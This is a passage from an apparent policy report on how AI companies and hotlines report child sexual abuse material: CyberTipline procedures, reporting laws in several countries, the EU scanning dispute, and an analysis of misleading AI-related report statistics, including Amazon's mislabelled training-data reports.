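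Police can sometimes avoid the problem by looking at NCMEC's copy of a known image. In *USA v. Peter Braun*, in the Eastern District of Wisconsin, prosecutors argued that the investigator had viewed identical images from NCMEC rather than the defendant's own files. NCMEC has no copy of a newly generated image, so an AI company that wants police to act quickly on one should have a trained employee look at it and record that in the report.

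### A known file, from upload to police

Suppose a man uploads a photograph of child sexual abuse to a chatbot and asks for an altered version. The company's software matches the photograph to a hash list and blocks the request. The company must still report him to the CyberTipline, because possessing the photograph is an apparent violation of section 2252A.

NCMEC's system also recognises the file. An analyst would have to label a new file with the type of content and the child's estimated age. These labels help police set priorities. Staff and software also look for signs that a child is in immediate danger. According to NCMEC, it passed on more than 53,000 urgent reports in 2025.

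NCMEC then tries to work out where the offence took place, usually from the IP address. The time and time zone matter because internet providers reassign addresses, and an error of an hour can point to the wrong household. NCMEC classes a report as a "referral" if it has enough information for police to act, usually user details, imagery and a possible location. It classes a report as "informational" if the company supplied too little information, or if the image is viral and people have reported it many times, so an informational report is not necessarily harmless. The man's photograph might be an old one shared by thousands of people, but his request for a new version gives police a reason to single him out, provided the company sends the conversation.

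NCMEC counted 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports in 2025. These add up to more than the 21.3 million reports it received, so some reports were probably counted more than once, and neither class's share can be reliably calculated from these figures.

The Ohio report goes to the state's Internet Crimes Against Children Task Force, one of a national network of police units. If NCMEC knew only that the man was in the United States, the report would go to federal agencies, as 153,000 reports did in 2025. Most reports go to other countries, since 77 percent involved users abroad. NCMEC works with police in 170 countries and territories. Under a December 2025 amendment recorded in the U.S. Code, NCMEC must also pass on all the supplemental data in a report. The detective in Ohio can then ask the internet provider who was using the address, and get warrants for the man's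 home and his chatbot account.

### A request with no picture

When a user types a request for a sexual picture of a child and the model refuses, there is no file to match, so the duty to report depends on the words of the request. If the child is invented, the most obvious crime is an attempt to make an obscene image under section 1466A, so the company probably has no duty. If the user names a neighbour's daughter, the request may be an attempt or a plan to make an altered image of a real child. Section 2258A allows, but does not require, companies to report child pornography offences that someone may be planning. If a user describes a plan to abuse a child without mentioning images, the company may have to rely on the emergency exception in federal privacy law to report it.

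NCMEC receives such reports, including ones about users who asked a model for help with abusing a child. Police may find these reports harder to use. Pfefferkorn (2024) questions whether the Constitution allows police to search someone's home because of lawful images alone, but suggests that judges would be reluctant to refuse a warrant. A search based only on a typed request for an image that never existed raises similar doubts. The case for a warrant is much stronger when a report includes details that point to a real child.

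| Detail in the report | Known file uploaded | Text-only request |
|---|---|---|
| Account name, email or phone number | Helps to identify the suspect | Helps to identify the suspect |
| IP address with date, time and time zone | Lets NCMEC choose the police force | Lets NCMEC choose the police force |
| The file or its hash | Shows what he possessed | None exists |
| The full conversation | Shows whether he wanted new images of the victim | Usually the only evidence |
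| A child's name, school or relationship to the user | May reveal a second victim | May reveal a child in danger |

A text-only report is almost useless if it omits the conversation, but a report of a known file can still lead to an arrest without the conversation. Either kind of report is unlikely to reach the right police force unless it gives some indication of the user's location.

### The companies that left out the location

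More than 10 percent of the technology industry's reports in 2025 lacked the information NCMEC needed to determine where the offence occurred. NCMEC named twelve companies for which this was true of more than half their reports. Four are AI businesses: Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), the image-generation company Invoke AI, and X.AI. The others include Zoom, Grindr and Box.

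The list covers only companies that made at least 100 reports, so it leaves out any company that had little to report because it never looked for abuse material. Just over 300 of the more than 2,000 companies registered to report did so in 2025.

Amazon's reports came from scans of public web data, so there was no user to locate, but they omitted the web addresses that would let NCMEC ask hosts to remove the pictures. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, Amazon (2026) said that it had since withdrawn the false reports, supplied the addresses it had for the 4,376 confirmed files, and added filters to reduce errors. A chatbot company normally receives an IP address with every request, so its omissions are harder to excuse.

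NCMEC reported significant improvements in early 2026 by Amazon AI Services, X.AI and Grindr, which led to more usable referrals or removal notices. It did not mention Character Technologies or Invoke AI. The improvement at X.AI is consistent with the arrests that the company credits to its 2026 reports, but it doesn't resolve Jane Doe 4's complaint, which concerns a single report.

These improvements are voluntary, and a company could reverse them without breaking section 2258A. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* calls for reporting standards that would make reports easier to act on. The STOP CSAM Act of 2026, a U.S. Senate proposal, would go further by requiring companies to report within 60 days and to include the user's name, email address and IP address if reasonably available. Companies would also have to indicate whether AI had made or altered an image, which would be clearer than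 the current form's ambiguous "Generative AI" box. Civil penalties would range from $50,000 to $250,000.

The proposal would not put section 1466A back on the list of crimes that companies must report. Companies would have to send images and messages only if they had found them in a publicly available place, or if a user who complained wanted them included. Its drafters were probably trying to avoid the Fourth Amendment problem that compulsory searches raise. A picture that someone made in a private chat could therefore stay out of the report, although the company would have to disclose the account and the IP address.

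## Reporting duties outside the United States

NCMEC traced 9 percent of its 2025 reports to uploads inside the United States and 77 percent to uploads abroad, and could not place the rest. The largest social networks and chatbot companies are American, so section 2258A serves as a reporting law for much of the world. Foreign companies also report voluntarily and make up 23 percent of the companies registered to report.

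Other countries' laws matter most for services based elsewhere and for pictures, such as cartoons, that American companies need not report.

### The European Union

No EU law yet requires every online service to report the CSAM it finds, and companies may not be allowed to look for it in private messages.

#### The temporary exemption

The ePrivacy Directive, a 2002 law on the confidentiality of communications, has covered webmail and messaging apps since December 2020. Without an exemption, a company that scans its users' messages for abuse images breaks that law. EU legislators passed a temporary exemption in 2021 and later extended it to 3 April 2026 while they negotiated a permanent law.

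The Commission then asked to extend the exemption by two years. In March the European Parliament backed a narrower version that let companies look for previously unidentified abuse images only after a specific report, but it could not agree on terms with the Council. Members rejected the extension on 26 March by 311 votes to 228, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). The exemption expired on 3 April. The next day Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would keep scanning anyway, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*.

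In July the Parliament and the Council restored the exemption until 3 April 2028. The text is in the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026). Scanning remains voluntary, but a company that relies on the exemption has to meet conditions, including these:

- A person must confirm any newly discovered abuse image before the company reports it.
- The company must report every verified suspicion without delay, either to the police or to an organisation that works against child sexual abuse, such as NCMEC.
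- It must publish its error rates every year.

The exemption does not cover audio, or messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" appear to stop a company from checking a picture on the sender's phone just before the app encrypts it.

The exemption covers realistic generated images because it uses the 2011 directive's definition. Chatbots probably fall outside the exemption, since a user who writes to a model is not communicating with another person. If so, a chatbot company would not need the exemption to check requests, but general data protection law would still apply.

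#### Crimes that threaten life or safety

Article 18 of the Digital Services Act applies to hosts of any size. A host that learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens somebody's life or safety must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned. If it cannot tell which country that is, it can inform the authorities where it is based, or Europol, the EU's police agency.

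The act's preamble gives the offences in the 2011 directive as examples, so the duty can cover child sexual abuse material as well as an abuser's stated plans. A host could still argue that a picture of an invented child threatens nobody's safety. A company that generates images has to report under Article 18 only if it counts as a host. That is doubtful when it generates a picture and more likely when it stores one in a user's account.

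The EU AI Act's incident reporting rules add little. The main duty falls on providers of high-risk systems, a category that does not normally include image generators. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. A model repeatedly producing CSAM might count as a serious incident, because the definition includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The report would describe a fault in the model and go to a regulator that does not look for offenders or victims.

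#### The stalled regulation

The Commission proposed a permanent regulation in May 2022. The Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2026) sets out what negotiators had provisionally agreed by June. Services exposed to abuse would have to assess and reduce the risk. Companies would report to a new EU Centre, which would discard obviously unfounded reports, and the police would assess the rest. Companies would not tell the user about a report for six months.

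The Parliament wanted the reporting rules to apply nine months after the law enters into force, while the Council wanted 48 months. The summary mentions hosts, messaging services and app stores but has no category for AI generators, so a chatbot company could dispute the reporting duty on the same grounds as Article 18.

Tar (2026), in *No final deal on EU child abuse draft law*, reports that talks on 29 June settled almost everything except detection. Another round in September also failed. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, describes a leaked German diplomatic cable about the plans of Ireland, which chairs the Council until the end of December. According to the cable, Ireland hoped for a deal on 8 December and was considering bypassing the Parliament's negotiators by approaching the leaders of its political groups. Ireland denied having contacted the group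 leaders.

### The United Kingdom

Britain imposes a general duty on online services to report child sexual exploitation and abuse to the National Crime Agency (NCA). According to Ofcom's *Duty to report child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content*, the duty has applied since 7 April 2026 to services on which users can share material with each other, and search services will follow later. Ministers first set the duty to start on 3 November 2025, but revoked those regulations the day before and replaced them. Services of any size must report material once they detect it, whether through a user's complaint or their own software, but the duty does not require them to search for it.

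A foreign service has to report only material linked to Britain, for example because it was uploaded there or a suspected victim is there. It need not report to the NCA anything it has already sent to a foreign body such as NCMEC, which passes British cases on. This avoids most duplication, but a company that reports only what American law requires will miss some material. If a user in Leeds uploads an obscene cartoon of a child to an American network and a moderator finds it, Section 2258A does not require the network to report it. However, the cartoon is illegal to possess in Britain, so the network must report it to the NCA unless it chooses to send it to NCMEC.

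Ofcom can fine a company that does not comply, up to the same limits that apply in its investigation of X. Giving false information in a report is a crime. An honest mistake should not lead to prosecution, but the offence gives companies a reason to be careful that American law mostly does not provide.

The duty covers a generated image that someone posts on a social network, but not one that a user makes in a standalone chatbot and keeps there. It is less clear whether the duty covers sites where users build chatbots for each other. In 2024 Ofcom wrote that whatever those chatbots produce is user-generated content. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, calls that interpretation questionable.

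On 8 December, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) announced a consultation on how ministers should use their new power to extend the Online Safety Act, covering image, video and audio generators as well as chatbots. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and regulations are due later that year. The announcement says providers would have to assess and reduce the risk of illegal output, but it does not mention reporting. If the regulations leave reporting out, the provider of a British image generator could block a man's requests for illegal pictures of his niece without telling the police.

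### Canada and Australia

Canada's 2011 reporting law, as it stood in 2025, covered anyone who provides internet access, content hosting or email to the public. A provider that learns of a web address where CSAM may be publicly available must report the address to the hotline run by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone has used its service for a CSAM offence, it must notify the police and preserve the data for 21 days, compared with one year in the United States. A report made under a foreign law satisfies the duty to tell the hotline but not the duty to tell the police.

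Canadian criminal law covers sexual pictures of a person "depicted as" under 18, so it includes wholly synthetic images. A chatbot that stores its users' pictures might count as a content host, but an app that returns a picture without storing it probably would not. The maximum fine for a company's first failure to report was C$10,000, which is trivial for a large company.

In Australia, an internet provider or content host commits a crime if it knows that its service gives access to particular child abuse material and does not refer the details to the Australian Federal Police within a reasonable time. The definition of this material includes a representation of a person who appears to be under 18, so a generated image counts. As in Canada, the wording applies more clearly to a site that stores the image than to a company whose model made it.

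The eSafety standard that governs model hosts and image generators also requires a report to the authorities when material shows a serious and immediate threat to the life or safety of someone in Australia. This requirement would cover evidence of continuing abuse, but rarely an image of an invented child.

### India

In India, anyone who knows that an offence under the Protection of Children from Sexual Offences Act 2012 has taken place, or fears that one is likely, must tell the police. An adult who fails to do so can go to prison for up to six months. Under rules made in 2020, anyone who receives CSAM, or learns that somebody is storing or distributing it, must report it to the police or the national cybercrime portal. An online intermediary must also hand over the material and information about its source.

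The act's definition has included computer-generated images "indistinguishable from an actual child" since 2019, as well as altered images that appear to depict a child. The duty applies to any person, so it covers an AI company whether or not the company counts as a host.

India's Supreme Court held in *Just Rights for Children Alliance v. S. Harish* (2024) that an intermediary that reports to NCMEC must also report to the Indian police, and that it can lose its legal protection for users' material if it does not. An American company with Indian users may therefore have to report the same file twice, which the British rules try to prevent.

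A reporting duty on individuals can cover images that no company sees, such as a fake nude of a schoolgirl in an encrypted group chat. But a recipient who hesitates for a week has already broken the law, which gives them a reason to stay silent.

| Place | Who must report | To whom | What triggers the duty | Generated images | AI services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 18 | Hosts | Police or judicial authorities of the country concerned | Suspected crime that threatens life or safety | Covered if the crime threatens someone | Only if they count as hosts |
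| UK | Services where users share material | NCA, or a foreign body such as NCMEC | Detecting the material | Covered, including drawings | Standalone chatbots outside |
| Canada (2025) | Access, hosting and email providers | Hotline or police | Learning of a web address, or grounds to believe someone used the service for an offence | Covered | Unclear |
| Australia, criminal code | Internet providers and content hosts | Federal Police | Knowing of particular material | Covered | Unclear |
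| India | Everyone | Police or cybercrime portal | Knowing or fearing an offence, or receiving the material | Covered if realistic | Covered |

### One image made in France

Suppose a man in Lyon uploads a photograph of a neighbour's 12-year-old daughter to an American company's image generator and gets a sexually explicit picture of her. The company's classifier flags the picture, and an employee looks at it.

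The company now has actual knowledge of an apparent crime involving an identifiable child, so it must report to the CyberTipline. American law applies wherever the user is, because the company is American. NCMEC traces the upload to France by its IP address and passes the report to the French police, whose national unit for crimes against minors handles such cases. If the company omits the IP address, the report may not reach France. If the man uses a server in the Netherlands to hide his location, the report may go to the Dutch police first.

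If the company stores the picture in the man's account, Article 18 may also require it to inform the French authorities directly. The company has good reason to treat the girl's safety as threatened, because she lives next door to a man who makes such pictures. A CyberTipline report does not literally meet this duty, because it goes to NCMEC, a private American body, and not to a member state's authorities. A cautious company would report to both and mention the CyberTipline report in its notice to the French authorities, so that the police do not open two cases.

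The man then posts the picture on a small French forum. The forum has no duty to report it under American law, though it could register with NCMEC voluntarily. French law requires hosts to promptly tell the authorities about illegal activity reported to them, and Article 18 may apply too. A visitor who sees the picture can report it to Pharos, the police's online portal, or to the hotline Point de Contact.

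He also sends the picture through an end-to-end encrypted app to a contact in Leeds. The app's operator cannot see it, so it reports nothing. If the contact complains, the operator has detected material linked to Britain and must report it to the NCA, unless it reports to NCMEC. By then three countries' authorities may hold reports about the same picture. NCMEC acknowledges that a report it sends to one country can involve victims or offenders in others.

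If the man had used an open model on his own computer, the first report would probably have come from the forum, and there would probably have been no report if he had kept the picture to himself.

### Whether companies should have to scan

The Commission's 2022 proposal would have let authorities order services to scan messages, including encrypted ones. Denmark tried to revive compulsory scanning when it chaired the Council in 2025, but gave up that autumn after several governments objected, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*. Negotiators now disagree mainly about how far companies may search private messages voluntarily, and when an authority may order a search. Rudl reports that the Parliament's negotiators would allow searches only of particular users, only with a judge's approval, and only for known material.

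People who favour wider scanning point out that the present system depends on a few companies choosing to look for abuse images, since a company that never looks has nothing to report. Five services made more than three quarters of the company reports NCMEC received in 2025. Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, warned in March that letting the exemption lapse would damage criminal investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. The Internet Watch Foundation told the Irish government in December that children's safety was at risk without a deal, according to O'Keeffe's *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (2026).

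Opponents say scanning treats every user as a suspect. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens in the Parliament, told Rudl that any text allowing mass surveillance would be illegal and would fail in court. The Council's lawyers raised similar doubts about compulsory orders in a 2023 opinion that later leaked. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the Parliament who campaigns against the proposal, objects to voluntary scanning as well. In *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update* (2026), he calls a permanent exemption for it a "dirty deal".

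Encrypted messages are the hardest part of the dispute, because the service cannot read them. The usual proposal is to check each picture on the sender's phone before it is encrypted. Supporters say this leaves the encryption intact. Security researchers answer that it defeats the purpose of encryption, since software on the phone still inspects the message, and that a government could later add other material to what the software searches for. Apple announced such a system for photographs in 2021 and abandoned it the next year. In Britain, the Online Safety Act lets Ofcom order a service to use approved technology to find CSAM even in private messages, but ministers said in 2023 that it could do so only where technically feasible.

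Four of the largest companies kept scanning during the four months without an exemption, so reports from those months cannot show what would happen if scanning stopped and cannot be used to test these claims.

Generated images make it harder to decide whether to require companies to scan private messages, because a search limited to known material would miss every new image, and classifiers would wrongly flag many messages. The case for requiring checks is stronger for companies that run image generators, since users send their requests to the company's own model and checking them does not mean reading anyone's correspondence.

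## What the evidence shows about strain on detection and reporting

NCMEC counted 4,700 CyberTipline reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. About 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which was checking pictures it had collected to train its models. Amazon says that none of these reports concerned a generated image and that nearly all of them were mistakes. People who argue that generated images are overwhelming the reporting system often cite the yearly totals.

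### Inside the 1.5 million

NCMEC first broke down the figure in *The Work Never Stops*, published on 31 March 2026. It has since removed Amazon's reports from its headline number, which is now "more than 400,000" for 2025. The table adds Amazon's reports back and compares each group with the 21.3 million reports of all kinds that the CyberTipline received in 2025. NCMEC rounds most of these numbers down.

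| What the report concerned | Reports | Share of all reports | Did a model make an image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million | 5.2 percent | No |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | 12,000 | 0.06 percent | Unlikely in most cases |
| Users generating or possessing generated CSAM | 7,000 | 0.03 percent | Yes |
| Users uploading a file and typing a request, to try to generate CSAM | 30,000 | 0.14 percent | Unknown |
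| Users putting a CSAM file into an AI tool, without a typed request | 145,000 | 0.7 percent | Unknown |
| Other uses, such as sexual chat | 3,000 | 0.01 percent | Not necessarily |
| Some link to AI, but no explanation | 200,000 | 0.9 percent | Unknown |

About 182,000 reports concern users who made, possessed or tried to make generated CSAM. That is the best single figure for criminal use of AI tools, but in 145,000 of these reports the user gave an AI service a file that was already CSAM. Some of those users may have received an altered image of the victim, and NCMEC does not say how many. In the rest of the 145,000, the company detected an illegal photograph, much as a cloud storage company does when a customer uploads one.

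Half of the remaining 400,000 reports contain no explanation of how the user used AI. In March, NCMEC put this group at 133,000, and all the groups added up to about 1.43 million, some 70,000 short of the stated total. The increase since then roughly closes that gap, probably because NCMEC had a batch of reports that it could not classify and later added them to the unexplained group. Even if every unexplained report and all 182,000 reports about users involved generated images, they would make up less than 2 percent of what the CyberTipline received.

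Removing Amazon's reports also changes the growth rate. According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Amazon's AI account filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If Amazon marked those as AI-related too, they make up nearly half of that year's 67,000. Reports from everybody else would then have risen from about 36,000 in 2024 to 400,000 in 2025, an elevenfold increase, compared with the sixfold increase that NCMEC's current figures suggest.

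Part of that growth comes from better detection. A company that starts checking what users upload to its chatbot will file reports about conduct that nobody noticed the year before. Reports also outnumber suspects. Fernández (2026), who handles government affairs for xAI, told Senator Chuck Grassley that the company filed over 135,000 reports in 2025 and later resubmitted reports on 28,255 users with fuller information. If those users account for all the 2025 reports, xAI filed nearly five per user.

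### How Amazon's reports came to stand for generated images

Amazon reports what it finds in its training data through a separate account, Amazon AI Services. In 2024 the account filed about 84 reports a day. In the first half of 2025 it filed 380,000, or more than 2,000 a day.

In July 2025, the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 reports of AI-related CSAM from companies in the first half of the year, under a headline saying that generated images were flooding the internet. A day later the newspaper corrected the story to say that the reports included attempts to create material as well as finished material, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*. The correction was also wrong, since most of the reports involved neither. NCMEC published a more careful blog post some weeks later but did not break the number down.

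Pfefferkorn found that the press release for a Senate bill on keeping CSAM out of training data cited the story as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate. The reports came from a company cleaning its training data, so they did not measure how many images models were generating.

Amazon's account filed roughly 718,000 more reports in the second half of the year, nearly 4,000 a day. Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) made the explanation public on 29 January 2026. The full text is in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon told the reporters that none of its reports concerned generated material. Its software had compared web data with a list of known abuse images, using an "over-inclusive threshold" that accepted many false matches to avoid missing real ones.

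Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that Amazon's reports were "inactionable" because they gave almost no information about where the material came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online. Amazon replied that it lacked those details because of how it sourced the data.

#### The "Generative AI" box

Pfefferkorn wrote to NCMEC the same day. The reporting form has a single box marked "Generative AI". The form's technical documentation says the box is for files that the company believes a model generated, but companies have ticked it for many other reasons, including old photographs in training data, typed requests with no picture, and users who upload known CSAM to a chatbot. NCMEC had told her about this ambiguity in an interview in February 2025, five months before the newspaper story.

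She proposed a form with separate options for these cases. She calculated that at least 78 percent of the reports with the box ticked in the first half of 2025 involved no generated CSAM, since Amazon had filed 380,000 of those 485,000 reports. She argued that the misunderstanding misled legislators about the problem and about how much money NCMEC needed. She also argued that it was unfair to Amazon, because it made the company's models look uniquely prone to generating CSAM when the company was in fact checking its data.

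NCMEC accepted part of this in its reply, which Pfefferkorn added to her letter on 30 January. It was in the early stages of a multi-year rebuild of its reporting system to allow more detailed reports. But companies choose almost everything they send, so a better form would help only if they filled it in. Amazon had sent neither the files nor their hashes. NCMEC added that it had learned of the false positives only the week before.

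Both sides have a point. Separate options on the form would have let Amazon identify its reports with no extra effort, and the public total would have made sense from the start. But the existing form has a comments field, where one standard sentence would have explained all 1.1 million reports. Amazon also gives NCMEC money and holds a seat on its board, so the two had ways to talk. Neither has publicly explained why journalists got the answer first.

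#### What Amazon found when it looked

Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Amazon on 8 April 2026. Amazon replied two weeks later that people had now reviewed the 1,098,047 flags from 2025 and confirmed 4,376 as CSAM, and that it had retracted the other 99.60 percent.

Most of the files Amazon reported turned out not to be CSAM. Newspaper readers had thought they were new AI-generated images. After the Bloomberg story, Pfefferkorn at first thought they were copies of known photographs of real victims.

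Amazon could have afforded to review the files before reporting them instead of afterward. At 30 seconds a file, checking 1.1 million files takes about 9,150 hours, or roughly a year's work for five people. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), Amazon, which says it scanned billions of items, now has a person confirm each match from the public web before reporting it, and includes the file and its source address. This weakens Amazon's January explanation that the nature of the data prevented it from sending more information.

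Amazon's reports probably took up little police time, because without a location or a file there was little anybody could investigate. They did more harm by delaying removal, since some of the 4,376 confirmed images may have stayed online for more than a year before Amazon supplied the addresses it had.

The correction went too far. McNulty had told Bloomberg that, apart from Amazon's, the AI-related reports came in "really, really small volumes", and Pfefferkorn concluded that generated CSAM had never increased massively. Two months later, NCMEC's breakdown listed more than 180,000 reports about users of AI tools. Pfefferkorn's conclusion may still hold for finished images, given the 7,000 reports of users who made or possessed them, but not for attempts to misuse the tools.

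### Generated files that companies did not label

Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff labeled more than 158,000 images and videos in CyberTipline reports as AI-generated. Companies marked just over 11,000 files that way in the same period, or about one for every 14 that NCMEC labeled, although the reporting form has had the option since October 2023.

Amazon's reports do not seem to be part of the 11,000, presumably because they contained no files to mark. Companies ticked the box on more than a million reports that involved no generated image, and left it blank on most of the files that NCMEC judged to be generated.

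The gap has several possible causes. A company that finds a file by hash matching may never look at it, and the matching does not depend on how the picture was made. A moderator who does look may be unable to tell whether the file is AI-generated, or may see no reason to say so, since the law does not require it. As a result, the work of identifying generated files falls to one nonprofit instead of 300 companies.

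The 158,000 files are those the analysts recognised as generated. Their judgement is hard to check, and some generated images have certainly passed as photographs. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) writes that its analysts used to mention an overly polished look as a sign of generated images. In 2025 they found that this sign no longer worked, because many generated images were now grainy, badly lit and ordinary.

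Even so, the 158,000 generated files are few beside the more than 14.6 million files that NCMEC labelled in 2025. They arrived over three years, but even if they had all arrived in 2025, they would have made up 1.1 percent of that year's total.

### What the hotlines count

Hotlines outside the United States count different things, and their headlines can suggest opposite trends, as the IWF's figures for 2025 show.

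IWF's *Charity urges for 'zero tolerance' of 'dangerous' AI child sexual abuse* (2026) gives a total for the year of 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos, 14 percent more than in 2024. IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives the number of reports that contained such material, which rose from 193 to 491. One report can contain many images, so the two figures can change at very different rates.

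Videos account for the whole increase in files. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) gives 3,440 generated videos for 2025 and 13 for 2024. If these counts are on the same basis as the 14 percent increase, the foundation found about 7,000 generated still images in 2024 and 4,586 in 2025, a fall of about a third. Offenders may have switched to video as the models improved, or analysts may have found a few large collections in 2024.

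Because the number of images fell in 2025, this year's rise is much steeper when measured against 2025 than against 2024. The foundation assessed 6,310 generated images in the first half of 2026, 40 percent more than in all of 2025, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). That comparison uses a slightly lower figure for 2025, 4,512, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). The new count leaves out videos, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026). The half-year total is about a tenth below the number of images implied for the whole of 2024, so the pace in 2026 is still the fastest of the three years.

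These are all counts of what analysts found and assessed, so they depend on where the analysts looked and for how long. They do not measure how much generated material exists.

#### Children who report their own images

Report Remove, which the IWF runs with the helpline Childline, lets people under 18 in Britain report sexual images of themselves. Since 2025 they have been able to say they believe an image is fake. According to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026), 397 reports included at least one suspected fake in 2025, and 420 did in the first half of 2026. Analysts confirmed that the images met the legal definition of CSAM in 221 of the 2025 reports and 268 of the 2026 reports.

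The numbers are tiny compared with the CyberTipline's, but each report comes from a child who recognised themselves. Analysts confirm that an image is illegal, but the child judges whether it is fake. Children are well placed to know that an event never happened, though some may call a real image fake out of embarrassment. The option to call an image fake was new in 2025, so part of the increase may come from children learning that it exists.

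#### The international network

INHOPE's *Annual Report* for 2025 gives the largest total. Its member hotlines exchanged 4,781,125 records of suspected CSAM, compared with 1,055,210 in 2024. INHOPE calls this a rise of 450 percent, but the new figure is about 4.5 times the old one, which is a rise of 353 percent.

The 2024 figure is also uncertain. NMHH, the Hungarian authority that runs a member hotline, gives INHOPE's 2024 total as 2,497,438 in *A record number of two and a half million URLs* (2025), which would make the rise 91 percent. Each record is a web address for a single image or video, so the same picture on ten sites counts ten times. Bulgaria's hotline processed 72 percent of the 2025 records, about 3.4 million, so the increase may largely reflect how much that one hotline searched.

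INHOPE does not say what share of these records models generated, so the total cannot show strain from AI. Its quarterly figures are more useful. In the first quarter of 2026, 28 hotlines received 345,812 reports, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Latest hotline trends* (2026). Of these, 8,077 (2.3 percent) involved computer-generated CSAM, 151 percent more than in the previous quarter. Ireland's hotline found 1,544 computer-generated depictions while processing 61,317 reports in 2025, according to Irish Examiner's *Reports of computer-generated child sexual abuse material rose 325% last year* (2026).

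"Computer-generated" is a broader category than "made by an AI model". In INHOPE's *Hotlines Report Sharp Increase in Synthetic and AI-Generated Imagery* (2026), some members describe a 2,000 percent increase in virtual content since 2023, but mainly in animated or stylised pictures, most of which nobody would mistake for photographs.

| Source | Count | Unit | Share of the source's total |
|---|---|---|---|
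| NCMEC, 2023 to 2025 | 158,000 | Files that staff judged to be generated | At most 1.1 percent of the files labelled in 2025 |
| IWF, 2025 | 4,586 | Realistic generated images that are illegal | 1 percent of illegal images |
| IWF, 2025 | 491 | Reports containing realistic generated material | 0.16 percent of 312,030 confirmed reports |
| Report Remove, first half of 2026 | 420 | Reports in which a child believes an image is fake | Not published in the same release |
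| INHOPE, first quarter of 2026 | 8,077 | Reports of computer-generated CSAM | 2.3 percent of reports |
| Irish hotline, 2025 | 1,544 | Computer-generated depictions | About 2.5 for every 100 reports |

The organisations count separately and in different units, but generated material makes up no more than a few percent of the total in any of their counts. Most of the counts also show it growing quickly.

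### The people who handle the reports

The number of reports shows little about whether anyone can handle them, and the best study of that question predates the recent growth. In April 2024, Stanford researchers including Pfefferkorn and Thiel published an account of the CyberTipline based on interviews with 66 people, including police officers and staff of NCMEC and technology companies. Officers described receiving more reports than they could investigate. The bigger problem was deciding which to pursue, because many reports contained too little information to distinguish someone who had shared one old picture from someone who was abusing a child.

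The researchers blamed incomplete reports from companies, slow improvements to NCMEC's technology, and legal limits on opening files that no company employee had viewed. NCMEC had received only 4,700 AI-related reports in the previous year, so generated images cannot have caused the difficulties these officers described.

Newer evidence comes from a letter that NCMEC sent Grassley on 16 March 2026. The committee summarised it in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). NCMEC examined eight companies that together filed 81 percent of the reports in 2025, and identified these faults:

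- Meta had quality problems in nearly 1.2 million reports about the enticement or trafficking of children, many of which the police could not pursue.
- TikTok, which filed over 3.6 million reports, routinely included material unrelated to child exploitation.
- Discord also sent adult and violent content that had nothing to do with children, and left account and location details out of reports about chats.
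- Grindr included some form of location in 35 percent of its reports in 2024 and 4 percent in 2025.
- More than 90 percent of xAI's reports were originally unusable because they said too little about the user.

The closest evidence to a police assessment is officers' feedback on Snapchat's reports. Of the reports they commented on, officers judged over 80 percent unusable, often because the information did not help. Officers may be more likely to comment on bad reports than good ones, so the unusable share of all Snapchat reports could be lower. The summary does not include the number of reports that received feedback.

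These are NCMEC's descriptions, and some companies dispute them. Meta (2026) wrote that it was "disappointed" by the account of its reporting. NCMEC also complained that Meta sent duplicate reports. According to the committee's later summary, Meta fixed a fault that had produced around 3,900 duplicates in 2025. That number is negligible among nearly 11 million reports, though it may not cover every kind of duplication NCMEC meant.

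xAI and NCMEC tell different stories about the same improvement. Fernández writes that xAI promptly arranged a meeting when NCMEC raised the problem in late 2025. According to NCMEC, a meeting at xAI's headquarters was not enough, and it had to take the matter to X Corp. before xAI resubmitted its reports. They agree on the result, which is that xAI's 2026 reports contain names, email addresses and IP addresses where the company has them. Since Grassley's inquiry it has also included the wording of image requests, when there is any.

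xAI's own totals for 2026 are harder to reconcile. Fernández gave Grassley a figure of more than 127,000 reports by 22 April. In July, when xAI sued Terry Harwood, it claimed 73,604 for the year. The April number may include the reports from 2025 that xAI filed again in January. If so, a company can add to the CyberTipline's total simply by correcting its earlier mistakes.

#### Hotline analysts

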